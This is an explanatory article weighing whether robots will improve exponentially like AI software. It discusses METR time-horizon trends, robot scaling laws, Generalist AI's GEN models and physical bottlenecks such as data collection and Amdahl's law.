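# Whether robots improve exponentially as AI software does

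## What it means for robots to improve exponentially

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine, such as a robot arm, a humanoid or a driverless car. For decades, engineers programmed most robots to repeat one routine, such as tracing the same welding path thousands of times on a car assembly line. Many newer robots instead run on large neural networks like those behind chatbots. A common design, the vision-language-action model, turns camera images and an instruction in ordinary language into robot movements. Developers train it much as they train a language model, with pretraining on a large mixed dataset and then post-training on a particular task or robot.

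AI software has improved along curves that look exponential, and some people expect robots to do the same now that they run on similar models. Others doubt that robots can improve as fast, since they also depend on motors and gearboxes and each one has to be bought. The rate matters because an ability that doubles every seven months grows a thousandfold in about six years, while one that doubles every five years takes fifty years to grow as much.

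A quantity grows exponentially if it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. If its doubling time is T, a quantity that starts at Q0 reaches Q0 · 2^(t/T) after time t. This growth forms a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis. Exponential growth can be slow, although people often use "exponential" to mean fast. For example, savings at 2% annual interest grow exponentially but take 35 years to double.

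The definition needs a quantity to apply to, and one is hard to find for AI. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that progress can be called exponential only on a scale where each step represents the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius represents the same change in temperature, and that AI capability has no such scale. This objection applies less to robots, because some of what people want from them can be measured in hours and dollars, but it still matters a great deal which quantity a forecaster has in mind.

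### Four things that people call progress

Developers track prediction error during training. A language model assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or piece of a word), and its error is low when it gave a high probability to the token that came next. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) reports this error for the models behind ChatGPT and their successors, measured as log-perplexity on code held back from training. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for the newest. If the logarithms are natural, GPT-3.5 typically gave the right token a probability of 37%, and GPT-4 40%. For a robot, the equivalent error is the difference between the movement the model outputs and the movement a person made in a recorded demonstration.

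Success rate, the share of attempts at a task that succeed, cannot grow exponentially for long because it cannot exceed 100%. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives an example from software. On research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate of the company's agents doubled from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026. It can double only once more, to 92%. The improvement looks smaller when measured by the failure rate, which fell by less than a third, from 77% to 54%.

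An owner who wants to leave a robot unattended cares more about the mean time between failures than about the success rate. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the robot fails once every 1/(1 − p) attempts on average. A robot that picks an item from a bin every 30 seconds fails about every 50 minutes at 99% success, every eight hours at 99.9%, and every 83 hours at 99.99%. Raising the success rate from 99% to 99.99%, less than one percentage point, therefore makes the average time between failures 100 times longer.

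Another measure is cost per useful hour, which is everything the owner pays for the robot, including purchase, repairs, power and human supervision, divided by the hours of acceptable work it does. Suppose the robot costs $5 an hour to own and run, and its supervisor earns $30 an hour. If the supervisor can watch only one robot, a useful hour costs $35. If failures become rare enough for one person to watch ten robots, it costs $8. After that, a further hundredfold gain in reliability can save at most another $3. Hours between failures could keep doubling every few months while cost per useful hour hardly changed, until somebody built a cheaper robot. Cost per useful hour can also fall without the robot becoming more capable, for example if a manufacturer halves the price of its arm.

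### The software curve

Optimists expect robots to follow a trend measured by METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), which tests AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes with 50% probability. METR times skilled professionals on a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and runs AI agents on the same tasks. For each agent, it then fits an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. On a task that takes a person t minutes, the fitted chance is 1/(1 + (t/h)^b), where h is the time horizon in minutes and b sets how steeply success drops as tasks get longer.

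METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explains that the horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an AI can work unattended. A model also does not have an even chance of success on every task near its horizon. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A thousand one-hour problems in a row count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By that rule, a robot that folds shirts all day has a time horizon of a minute or so, even if it never fails. The software trend therefore concerns only time horizons, which are separate from how long a system runs between failures.

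METR originally estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. After enlarging its test from 170 to 228 tasks, METR found about the same doubling time for the whole period, 196 days, but shorter doubling times of 131 days for models since 2023 (with a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days) and 89 days for models since 2024. Over a year, a doubling time of 196 days multiplies the horizon by 3.6, one of 131 days by about 7, and one of 89 days by about 17.

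Robots probably could not improve at the faster rate, even on optimistic assumptions. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds the acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically. That suits reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and learns from a score. A program can run a suite of software tests in seconds, but checking whether a robot has made a bed properly takes a camera and some judgement, and somebody has to unmake the bed before the next try. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* (2026) also predicted that the doubling time would lengthen again to about seven months in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets.

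Newer measurements have not settled that question, because METR's test has too few long tasks to measure the newest models reliably. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and used estimates for the rest. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reported that METR's interval for another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes progress as fast and increasingly difficult to measure.

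The doubling time of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The choice of tasks affects the doubling time more, since METR's change of test alone cut the post-2023 estimate from 165 days to 131. A steady doubling time also may not mean steady progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a concrete example of Lewis's complaint about scales: tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so a horizon can go from 3 minutes to 30 far more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold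 gains.

METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can score them, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier ones. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the benchmark with records of real work inside AI companies. On the benchmark, Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of about four hours at 80% success, and one extrapolation put the best public models of late 2026 at 30 to 40 hours. In the companies' own work, Naam estimates that agents reached 80% success only on tasks of around nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes Naam's adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests. This gap is a reason to doubt that the benchmark trend would carry over to kitchens and building sites, which are messier than most code.

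Little of the software trend shows up in prediction error, though, and for robots that may be the most instructive thing about it. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a line to OpenAI's published series and found that log-perplexity fell by only about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and about seven times faster after that. During the slow period, between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, the time horizon rose from 3.5 minutes to 214, almost six doublings, while the fitted line for log-perplexity fell by about 0.05.

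Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concludes that OpenAI's gains from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. OpenAI acknowledges that such reasoning makes a model much more capable without changing its perplexity. Kaplan (2026), writing from Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, similarly notes that the error after pretraining helps to forecast how strong the pretrained model will be but does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. A robot model could also become far more useful while its pretraining error barely changed, or still mishandle a cup after that error had dropped substantially.

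### From a scaling law to a trend in time

Arguments that robots will improve exponentially often begin with a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, its data or its training compute. Researchers have fitted such laws to robot models as well as to language models. The usual form is a power law, a relation in which multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by another fixed factor. For data it reads

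L = (Dc/D)^a

where L is the error, D the amount of data, Dc a constant that sets the scale, and a an exponent that sets how steeply error falls. Each doubling of the data multiplies the error by 2^(−a), which is 0.93 if a = 0.1 and 0.81 if a = 0.3.

There is no time in this formula. To get a trend over the years, one has to add an assumption about how fast the data grows, and the result depends heavily on that assumption. Suppose first that the data doubles every T months, so that D = D0 · 2^(t/T). Putting this into the scaling law gives

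L = L0 · 2^(−at/T)

where L0 is the error at the start. This is an exponential decline, and the error halves every T/a months. If the data doubles every six months, the error halves every 60 months for a = 0.1 and every 20 months for a = 0.3. The wait is long because halving the error takes 2^(1/a) times as much data: about ten times as much for the steeper law, and 1,024 times as much for the shallower one.

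If a robot's failure rate were proportional to L, its hours between failures would double whenever L halved. For those hours to double every seven months, as in the long software trend, the data would have to double every 2.1 months with a = 0.3, or grow about fiftyfold a year. With a = 0.1, the data would have to double every three weeks, or grow more than a hundred-thousandfold a year.

Now suppose that the data grows linearly, by the same amount each month, as it does when a company keeps a fixed staff to record training examples by teleoperation, the remote control of robots by people. The error then falls roughly as t^(−a) rather than exponentially with time. With a = 0.3, a company that has one year's worth of recordings needs ten years' worth to halve its error, so it waits nine more years. The next halving takes another ninety. The scaling law is the same as before, and progress is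 slower because the data grows more slowly.

Error may not follow a power law. If it instead falls with the logarithm of the data, as in L = A − B · log2(D), each doubling of the data lowers it by the same amount, B, so even exponential growth in data brings only a linear decline in error. For example, if each doubling lowers the error by two percentage points and the data doubles every six months, an error of 30% would fall by four points a year. Such a formula can hold only over a limited range, since the error would eventually drop below zero. Many fitted laws also add a constant floor for whatever is unpredictable in the data, and then only the part of the error above the floor halves at regular intervals. OpenAI lists the unknown height of that floor among the weaknesses of its measure, and expects that near the floor, smaller drops in error will accompany larger gains in ability.

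The inputs to AI software grew exponentially. *METR Time Horizons* cites an estimate by Whitfill and colleagues that computing power for AI historically grew three- to fourfold a year, about as fast as time horizons did. Its author doubts that companies can keep this up much beyond 2030, when it would cost trillions of dollars. The post also says that progress sped up in 2024 and 2025 without faster growth in computing costs, because companies had found a better way to train AI. A robot maker that cannot multiply its data every year would need a similar discovery to improve exponentially.

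Some forecasters expect robots to improve exponentially as AI software does, because they run on similar models and their makers can scale up data and compute in the same way. Others expect scarce training data, hardware prices, mechanical wear and safety approval to slow that improvement or keep it from being exponential. A third group expects exponential improvement that starts later and is slower than software's at first, but accelerates as working robots collect data and help build more robots.

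## The case that robots will follow the software curve

The expectation that robots will improve as fast as AI software rests on four premises:

1. Robots now run on the same kind of model as chatbots.
2. These models obey scaling laws, so they get predictably better with more data and compute.
3. Developers can keep multiplying the data and the compute.
4. Once one robot has learned a skill, its maker can copy the skill to every other robot.

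If all four are true, robots should improve exponentially for as long as the inputs grow exponentially. The Economist, in a December 2026 article that the Hindustan Times republished, says robots will become "exponentially more capable" if the models that control them can repeat the recent advances of language models. In the same article, Alex Gajewski, a co-founder of the Californian robotics lab Pantograph, goes further and expects that in less than two years a robot will be able to assemble others like it. Gajewski reasons that AI can already plan long jobs, so once a robot can reliably perform a series of dexterous movements, it will have what it needs to chain them into complex tasks.

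### What a robot model inherits from the web

A vision-language-action model usually starts as a vision-language model trained on images and text from the web. That training taught the network what a mug looks like and what "the red one on the left" refers to. To make it control a robot, developers attach a second network, often called an action expert, that produces movements. They then train the combined model on recordings that pair camera images and an instruction with the movements somebody made. In principle, the robot can pick up a pineapple even if no recording contains one, because the network learned about pineapples from the web.

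*EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot-control model built at NVIDIA and two American universities. The model's vision-language part condenses the current camera images and the instruction into a set of numbers. Another part, the action expert, starts from random noise and uses those numbers and the positions of the robot's joints to refine it into a short sequence of wrist and finger movements. The robot carries these out, the cameras take new pictures, and the cycle repeats.

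Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, measured how much pretraining helped a robot pour water from a bottle into a mug. When they took DINOv2, a network pretrained on photographs, and trained it further on their own recordings, the robot scored 0.90 out of 1 in places it had never seen. It scored 0.03 when the same network started from random weights, and zero when they left the pretrained network unchanged and trained only the part that produces movements. The robot therefore needed both the pretraining and the further training. Using a larger pretrained network also helped, but enlarging the part that produces movements did not.

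*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field by the Shanghai AI Laboratory, reports that 97.6% of the examples in the first training phase of π0.5, a model from the company Physical Intelligence, came from sources other than mobile robots working in homes, such as other kinds of robot and the web. Yet the model can control mobile robots in homes it has never seen.

*Teach and Grow* (Nie, Liu and Wang, 2026) points out that web pretraining helps a robot understand an instruction or recognize an object, but does not by itself supply the geometry, dynamics and contact information the robot needs to act reliably. A million photographs of jars can show that lids turn, but not how hard to grip them. The first premise is therefore true of vision and language, but much less true of touch and force.

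### Language models as planners and drivers

A general language model can also run a robot without any training on robot data, usually by acting as a planner. It uses camera images to choose a step, such as grasping a bowl, then calls a separate program to work out the motion and checks new images before choosing the next step.

Nie and colleagues built such a system around OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra without changing the model's weights. From a few demonstrations, the system writes reusable skills. Each skill records what should change in the scene, when the skill applies and how to check that it worked, while the robot computes the grasp and path afresh each time. The system succeeded on 99.9% of attempts on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, and 92.4% on LIBERO-Plus, which varies conditions such as camera angle, lighting and object position. OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model from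 2024, scored 76.5% and 16.3% on the same two tests. That is fast progress, although both tests are entirely simulated.

Astra can also drive a robot directly. The Economist reports that with a robot arm and video from the robot's point of view, Astra can teach itself to paint the Golden Gate Bridge, although OpenAI did not design it to interact with the physical world. Nie and colleagues found that their system could also complete manipulation tasks without demonstrations, but not reliably enough for them to keep the resulting behavior. Step-by-step reasoning is also slow, so they leave continuous motion to faster controllers.

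A third approach is to have the language model write the robot's program. *Physical AI* describes an experiment in which a coding agent running GPT-6 Astra used a video of a robot's workspace to build a simulation of it, then developed a control program by trial and error in the simulation. Across 18 tasks on two robot arms, its programs succeeded at 10 in simulation and at 8 of those on the real arms. Astra did much worse on Video2World, a benchmark in which an agent has to rebuild a scene from a video so that the task in the video can be performed in it. It succeeded in only 10.7% of cases, even though it reproduced object shapes more accurately than any other agent.

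These systems are good evidence for the first premise, because each new language model can improve a robot's planning at no cost to the robot's maker. But better planning can't fully make up for clumsiness. If a job takes ten steps and each succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole job succeeds only 35% of the time, however good the plan. A better planner can notice a dropped bowl and try again, which helps a lot if the bowl hasn't broken. Gajewski's forecast therefore depends on how soon robots become reliably dexterous, which is mostly a question about the second premise.

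### Scaling laws measured on robots

For *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics* (2024), Sartor and Thompson reviewed 327 papers on robots that use large pretrained models, looking for experiments that varied the amount of data, model size or compute. Only 13% of the papers contained any. They extracted 424 series of results from these papers and fitted a separate power law to the failure rate in each series with three or more data points, which was about half of them. The exponent for data averaged 0.276, with a median of 0.217. At the median, halving the failure rate takes about 24 times as much data.

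At that rate, more data helps, but too slowly to make robots dependable on its own. The best success rate in each series averaged 67%. Going from 67% to 99% means failing 33 times less often, which would take about ten million times as much data at the median exponent. The exponent averaged 0.389 for tasks the robot had seen in training and 0.155 for unfamiliar ones. Halving failures therefore takes six times the data for familiar tasks, but almost ninety times for the unfamiliar tasks that a general-purpose robot will often face.

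Sartor and Thompson nonetheless conclude that performance improves notably faster with scale in robotics than in language. They compare their exponents with those OpenAI researchers measured for language models in 2020, which lie between 0.05 and 0.1. But the robot exponents apply to how often a task fails, while the language exponents apply to the error in predicting the next word. As OpenAI's perplexity series showed, a language model's success at tasks can rise sharply while its prediction error hardly changes. The comparison therefore doesn't show which field improves faster.

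The individual fits are also shaky. A power law with an added constant has three adjustable numbers, so it can often pass exactly through three points, whatever process produced them. The analysis concentrates on exponents between 0 and 1, which leaves out 13% of the series, including any in which more data made the robot worse. Only 24 of the 131 data series behind the average came from real robots, although their exponent was somewhat steeper, at 0.357.

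Lin and colleagues, mainly at Tsinghua University, ran a much more careful experiment on far fewer tasks. They recorded over 40,000 demonstrations with a handheld gripper and ran more than 15,000 trials on real robots. For the two main tasks, pouring water and placing a computer mouse on its pad, they trained models on recordings from 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 places, each with its own bottle or mouse. They tested each model in eight new places with new objects. Testers chose the model for each attempt at random and gave every model the same starting positions, so that their expectations wouldn't affect the scores.

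The shortfall from a perfect score fell as a power law in the number of places and objects, with exponents of 0.58 for pouring and 0.68 for the mouse task. Halving the shortfall took only about three times as many places. Performance did not follow a power law in the number of demonstrations. With 32 places, it stopped improving at about 1,600 demonstrations, or 50 per place. So a company that doubles its dataset by filming the same warehouses for another year may gain very little.

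Four people spent one afternoon recording two new tasks, folding towels and unplugging a charger, and robots trained on the recordings succeeded about 90% of the time in new places. The fitted law predicts that the mouse task would need 1,191 combinations of place and object to reach a score of 0.99, and the same calculation for pouring gives about 3,200. Collecting that much data would be a large but feasible job, if the law holds so far beyond the 32 combinations tested. The experiment trained each model on a single task, though, so it does not show how much data a robot would need to learn thousands of tasks.

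*GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* (2025) is the closest robotics equivalent to a language-model scaling study. Generalist AI, a startup that sells access to its robot models, trained GEN-0 on 270,000 hours of recorded manipulation from homes, warehouses and workplaces. The company pretrained models on different amounts of this data and post-trained each one on the same 16 sets of tasks, which included building with Lego and packing fast food. The models' error in predicting the next movement fell as a power law in the amount of pretraining data.

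Model size mattered too. Models with one billion parameters soon stopped improving as training went on, while those with six and seven billion continued to improve. Generalist calls this a phase transition, but a plateau is also what an ordinary scaling law would predict. The usual formula with both inputs is

L = F + (Nc/N)^n + (Dc/D)^a

where N is the number of parameters, F is the floor that no model can get below, and Nc and n play the same roles for model size as Dc and a do for data. More data shrinks only the last term. A small model therefore gets stuck at F + (Nc/N)^n, however much data it sees.

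Generalist AI also tested whether models with lower prediction error controlled robots better. In blind tests, where evaluators did not know which model was in control, models with more pretraining data succeeded more often after post-training on just 5.6 hours of task recordings. Success rates peaked at 99% on some tasks, but only with the full pretraining dataset and more than 550 hours of task recordings. Different people had collected the pretraining and post-training data in different places, so the models could not simply have memorized the test setting.

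Zheng and colleagues trained on people instead of robots. They used 20,854 hours of video, most of it from cameras that people wore on their heads while they worked, and estimated the wrist and finger movements from the images. To measure the effect of scale, they pretrained models on roughly 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours. The error in predicting human hand movements on new videos followed a logarithmic law almost perfectly:

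L = 0.024 − 0.003 · ln(D)

The paper gives D in hours, but the unit is presumably thousands of hours, because otherwise the formula would predict a negative error above about 3,000 hours, well inside the range tested. On that reading, the error fell from 0.024 to 0.015 as the data grew twentyfold.

The team then trained each model on recordings of a real two-armed robot doing fiddly jobs such as sorting cards and drawing liquid into a syringe. The average completion score rose from 0.30 to 0.71 as the pretraining data grew, and lower prediction error went with a higher score at every size. This is the most direct evidence that prediction error can forecast how well a robot will perform, but it rests on only five dataset sizes, two training runs for each and about ten trials per task and run. The score also gives credit for partial progress, so 0.71 does not mean that 71% of attempts succeeded.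 A robot that grasps a bottle and turns the cap three times, for example, gets 0.6 without removing the cap.

Five data points are too few to show whether the error follows a logarithmic law or a power law, and the difference matters for any forecast. A power law with an exponent of 0.16, drawn through the same two endpoints, stays within 3% of the logarithmic curve throughout the measured range. But at three million hours, the logarithmic law predicts zero error, while the power law still predicts more than a quarter of the error at 1,000 hours.

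### From 64% to 99% success

In April 2026 Generalist AI announced GEN-1, the result that proponents most often want to extrapolate. Average success was 19% for models trained on the task alone, 64% for GEN-0 and 99% for GEN-1, with only about an hour of robot data per task. These averages match the three tasks for which the company gives a full comparison:

| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
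|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing a robot vacuum | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

The robot also folded boxes in about 12 seconds each, almost three times as fast as GEN-0. Generalist acknowledges that some tasks it tried did not reach 99%, and that some jobs would need more than 99% to be useful.

GEN-1 clearly did more than move further along GEN-0's scaling law. If it had done only that, it would be powerful evidence for the second premise. The pretraining data roughly doubled, from 270,000 hours to over half a million, while the failure rate fell 36-fold. At the average exponent in Sartor and Thompson's data, doubling the pretraining data would cut failures by only 17%, from 36% to about 30%. Generalist AI also credits more compute, better pretraining methods, reinforcement learning from the robot's own attempts, human guidance and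 new ways of running the model, and it describes GEN-1 as a system rather than just a model.

Proponents can reasonably reply that AI software, too, improved largely through post-training and reasoning. On this view, GEN-1 shows that robots can benefit from the same kinds of discoveries, and a scaling law fitted to data alone understates how fast they will improve. But scaling laws would then no longer make progress predictable, because the forecast would depend on researchers continuing to find new methods. The two GEN models also lend little support to the inheritance argument, because Generalist trained GEN-1 on its own recordings without starting from a model of web images and text.

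The company's next model needed less data per task. Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* (2026) reports a model that can learn a new task from a single demonstration, without any change to its weights. The demonstration goes into the model's short-term context, much as a user puts an example into a chatbot's prompt. According to Bai (2026), in *Il robot impara gesti osservando per pochi secondi*, the robot succeeded 59% of the time on average across ten tasks after demonstrations of 3 to 12 seconds. That rose to 83% after ten small updates to the weights, using five minutes of data per task.

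Ted Xiao, a researcher who worked on Google DeepMind's robot models, compared the leap to first using GPT-3, as the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn) reported in *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展* (2026). GPT-3, a 2020 language model, showed that learning from a few examples in the prompt could work across a wide range of tasks. The comparison is apt in one respect, because according to Bai, Generalist did not train GEN-1.5 to learn from examples in its context and cannot explain exactly why it does. But a few seconds of video cannot teach a robot to grasp, and Generalist itself likens the demonstration to reminding the model of something it can almost do already. The company also calls the tasks simple and short. It did not deliberately include them in the training data, but that data's half a million hours of people handling things may well contain similar ones.

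All of these GEN results come from a company that wants customers for its models and chose the tasks itself. NVIDIA, where most of the EgoScale team works, sells the chips that robot developers use for training. These commercial interests are a reason to want independent replications, but other results point the same way. Academics ran the Tsinghua experiment, and *Physical AI* describes blind trials at the Toyota Research Institute, on real and simulated robots, in which a broadly pretrained model needed three to five times less data to learn a new task than a model trained on that task alone. Without post-training, however, the Toyota model gave mixed results.

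### What the laws take for granted

Developers use scaling laws to decide how to divide a computing budget between a larger model and more data. *Physical AI* lists three assumptions behind this use: every unit of data is equally informative, compute is the only cost, and lower loss (prediction error) means a better model. All three hold well enough for language models but less well for robots.

Robot data is repetitive. A thousand recordings of one arm at one table are so similar that a model gains little from the last few hundred, as the Tsinghua experiment showed. Generalist AI also found that the quality and diversity of its data mattered more than the volume. In one of its comparisons, mixing two kinds of recording from the same supplier led to a higher prediction error than either kind alone. So a law fitted to hours of data will predict poorly if the hours added later are cheaper or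 more repetitive.

A compute budget also leaves out the cost of collecting data. A language developer can download another billion words, but a robot developer usually has to pay somebody to make the recordings, and often to put the objects back afterwards. It therefore makes sense for robot developers to use more compute on each hour of data, but nobody has yet established the best robot model size for a given budget. The closest measurement *Physical AI* cites is from driving, where the best model size grew 1.5 times as fast as the dataset.

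The assumption about loss weakens the case most, because most robot scaling laws predict error on recorded actions. Lin and colleagues decided against using that error to compare their models because it often failed to match performance on the real robot. *Physical AI* cites another study, robomimic, in which the version of a model with the lowest error on held-out recordings did significantly worse than the version that succeeded most often.

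There is a mathematical reason for this. Recordings show what a skilled person did in situations that the person got into, but a robot has to act in situations that its own mistakes created. If it grips a cup slightly too high, the next camera image may look unlike anything in the recordings, so the next movement is worse, and so on. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed in 2010 that if a model errs with probability ε per step in the situations a demonstrator meets, its total extra cost over a task of T steps can grow in proportion to

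T² · ε

Doubling the length of the task can therefore quadruple the damage from the same prediction error. If the developers also collect corrections in the situations the robot gets into, and the robot can recover from a single wrong step with limited damage, the total damage grows only in proportion to the task's length. So two models with the same prediction error can differ greatly in how often they finish a job, depending on whether they have learned to recover. This may partly explain why GEN-1, which learned from its own attempts, improved so much more than its extra data would suggest.

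Developers don't always want a low prediction error. Generalist AI reports that some models with a relatively high error were better starting points for reinforcement learning because they kept several ways of doing a task. For example, a model that can grasp a cup by the handle or the rim will often predict a different grasp from the one a person chose, but it can try the other grasp if the first fails.

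Prediction error is still useful. It tracked real performance in the EgoScale experiment, and in the driving study it improved together with measures taken while the model was steering a vehicle. Large increases in training data probably lower the error and improve the robot, but small differences in error between similar models are weak evidence of which will perform better. Falling error is therefore a reason to expect better robots, but it can't be used to predict when they will be good enough for a particular job.

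Some jobs may also have a limit that more data cannot shift. In a simulated study that *Physical AI* summarizes, the number of demonstrations needed for a fixed success rate rose according to

log N = m/(P − c) + k

where N here is the number of demonstrations, P is how much positional error the task allows, c is the finest precision that the system can reach, and m and k are fitted constants. As P approaches c, the number of demonstrations goes to infinity. A robot that can place a plug to within a millimetre will never learn from recordings alone to fit one that allows half a millimetre. Adding a wrist camera or using more expert demonstrations lowered the limit, so better sensing can succeed where additional data fails.

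### If the inputs keep growing

Compute is unlikely to hold robots back soon. Zheng and colleagues pretrained their model on 256 processors, while the developers of leading language models use tens of thousands or more. Data is harder to scale up. Generalist's dataset grew from 270,000 hours to over 500,000 in five months, and at that rate it would double about every five and a half months. Whether that growth can continue depends on how companies gather the data. If it did continue, how much robots would improve depends mostly on which estimate of the scaling exponent is right.

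| Source of the exponent | Exponent | Data needed to halve the error | Time to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sartor and Thompson, unfamiliar tasks | 0.155 | 87 times as much | 36 months |
| Sartor and Thompson, all series | 0.276 | 12 times | 20 months |
| Sartor and Thompson, real robots | 0.357 | 7 times | 16 months |
| Lin and colleagues, pouring water | 0.579 | 3.3 times | 10 months |
| Lin and colleagues, placing a mouse | 0.683 | 2.8 times | 8 months |

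The last two rows hold only if the number of different places and objects grows as fast as the hours of recording, and all five hold only if the error can keep falling toward zero. Even in the best case, the error would take slightly longer to halve than METR's time horizon has taken to double over the long run. The comparison is rough because the two quantities are different, but it suggests that under these assumptions robots would improve exponentially and still fall behind software, unless new methods like those in GEN-1 made up the difference.

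Skills are much easier to copy between robots than between people. A trained model is a file that a maker can install on ten thousand identical robots overnight, whereas every human apprentice has to start from the beginning. Copying to a different kind of robot takes more work. In one of the EgoScale experiments, the team switched from a hand with 22 joints to a three-fingered hand with seven, on a robot with shorter arms. Pretraining on human video raised success by over 30 percentage points on both tasks tested, but the team first had to add some recordings from the new robot. GEN-1's hour of robot data per task serves a similar purpose, since its pretraining data contains no robots. Walking seems to transfer more easily. *Physical AI* describes a model trained on about 1,000 computer-generated bodies that could control two real robots, one four-legged and one two-legged, without further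 training.

Nie and colleagues suggest that robots in a fleet could share strategies and records of past failures, but that each should verify a shared skill for itself before relying on it. Even perfect copying would not improve the skill, though turning one robot that can fold boxes into ten thousand that can matters a great deal to the economy. Robots' capabilities would improve faster only if those ten thousand robots also sent back data that helped train the next model.

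## The case that physical bottlenecks break the curve

A maker can copy a trained model to ten thousand robots overnight, but many other steps in improving a robot are slower, such as collecting data, building and repairing the machine, and satisfying a regulator that it is safe. *When Bits Hit Atoms*, an essay on physical AI, calls the physical world "rate limiting", since adding processors doesn't make an hour of robot time pass any faster. Henrik Christensen, a roboticist at the University of California, San Diego, argues in Axios' *Why a humanoid robot isn't ready to take your job* (2026) that law, regulation and safety have to advance along with the technology.

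### The slowest stage sets the pace

Computer scientists have a formula for how much a job speeds up when only part of it gets faster. They call it Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl:

speed-up = 1/((1 − f) + f/s)

Here f is the share of the original time spent on the part that gets faster, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. Suppose a company takes 50 weeks to develop each new version of its robot, and 80% of that time, or 40 weeks, is software work. If AI makes the software work ten times faster, it takes 4 weeks. The other 10 weeks stay the same, so the whole cycle takes 14 weeks and runs about 3.6 times as fast. Even if the software work took no time, the cycle would run only five times as fast.

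| Speed of software work | Length of cycle | Speed-up of whole cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times as fast | 30 weeks | 1.7 times |
| 4 times | 20 weeks | 2.5 times |
| 8 times | 15 weeks | 3.3 times |
| 16 times | 12.5 weeks | 4 times |
| No time at all | 10 weeks | 5 times |

The first doubling of software speed saves 20 weeks, and the fourth saves two and a half.

This argument limits the speed of improvement, but it doesn't show that improvement will stop being exponential. If every new version doubles the robot's hours between failures, those hours double every 50 weeks at first and every 10 weeks at best, which is still exponential growth. The formula only rules out progress that keeps accelerating as the software does. To show that improvement won't be exponential, sceptics need a further claim, such as that each version will bring a smaller gain than the last, or that tests will take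 longer as failures become rarer. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2025), makes a claim of this sort about price. He says machines that lift real loads might become four times cheaper, but not exponentially cheaper.

The formula also treats the physical stages as fixed, but companies can shorten some of them. A hundred robots working side by side collect data a hundred times as fast as one. In simulation, a robot can repeat a movement many times in seconds, according to the Hindustan Times article. Other stages are harder to shorten, because a hundred robots running for a week reveal little about how a gearbox will wear in its third year.

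### What video of hands leaves out

The physical world may also limit what the software can learn. Brooks argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025) that robots trained on video of people's hands will not learn to use their own hands as people do. He has worked on robots since the 1970s, and his companies made the Roomba vacuum cleaner and the Baxter factory robot.

Robot makers hope to repeat the success of neural networks that learned to transcribe speech, label images and write text from huge numbers of examples. Those networks did better once engineers stopped giving them explicit rules about phonemes or the edges of objects. Figure and Tesla, which both make humanoids, decided to teach robots similarly, from video of people at work. Tesla had workers wear helmets and backpacks fitted with five cameras while they did tasks like folding T-shirts.

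But Brooks points out that engineers did a lot of work before the learning began. Before a speech recognizer learns from a microphone's signal, software usually boosts the high frequencies that matter for consonants, cuts the sound into overlapping slices of about 25 milliseconds and splits each slice into frequency bands. These methods grew out of work on telephone networks, where engineers had to find out how much of a voice they could discard before listeners stopped understanding it.

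Image networks had similar help. Software arranges the pixels in a grid that keeps neighbors together. A convolutional network, the type behind the 2012 breakthrough in image recognition, then looks for the same patterns everywhere in the picture, so it can recognize a cat in any corner. Its design drew on research into the visual cortex of cats and monkeys. Language models learn from writing, which people invented to carry language across distance and time. Engineers break the writing into tokens before the main training starts.

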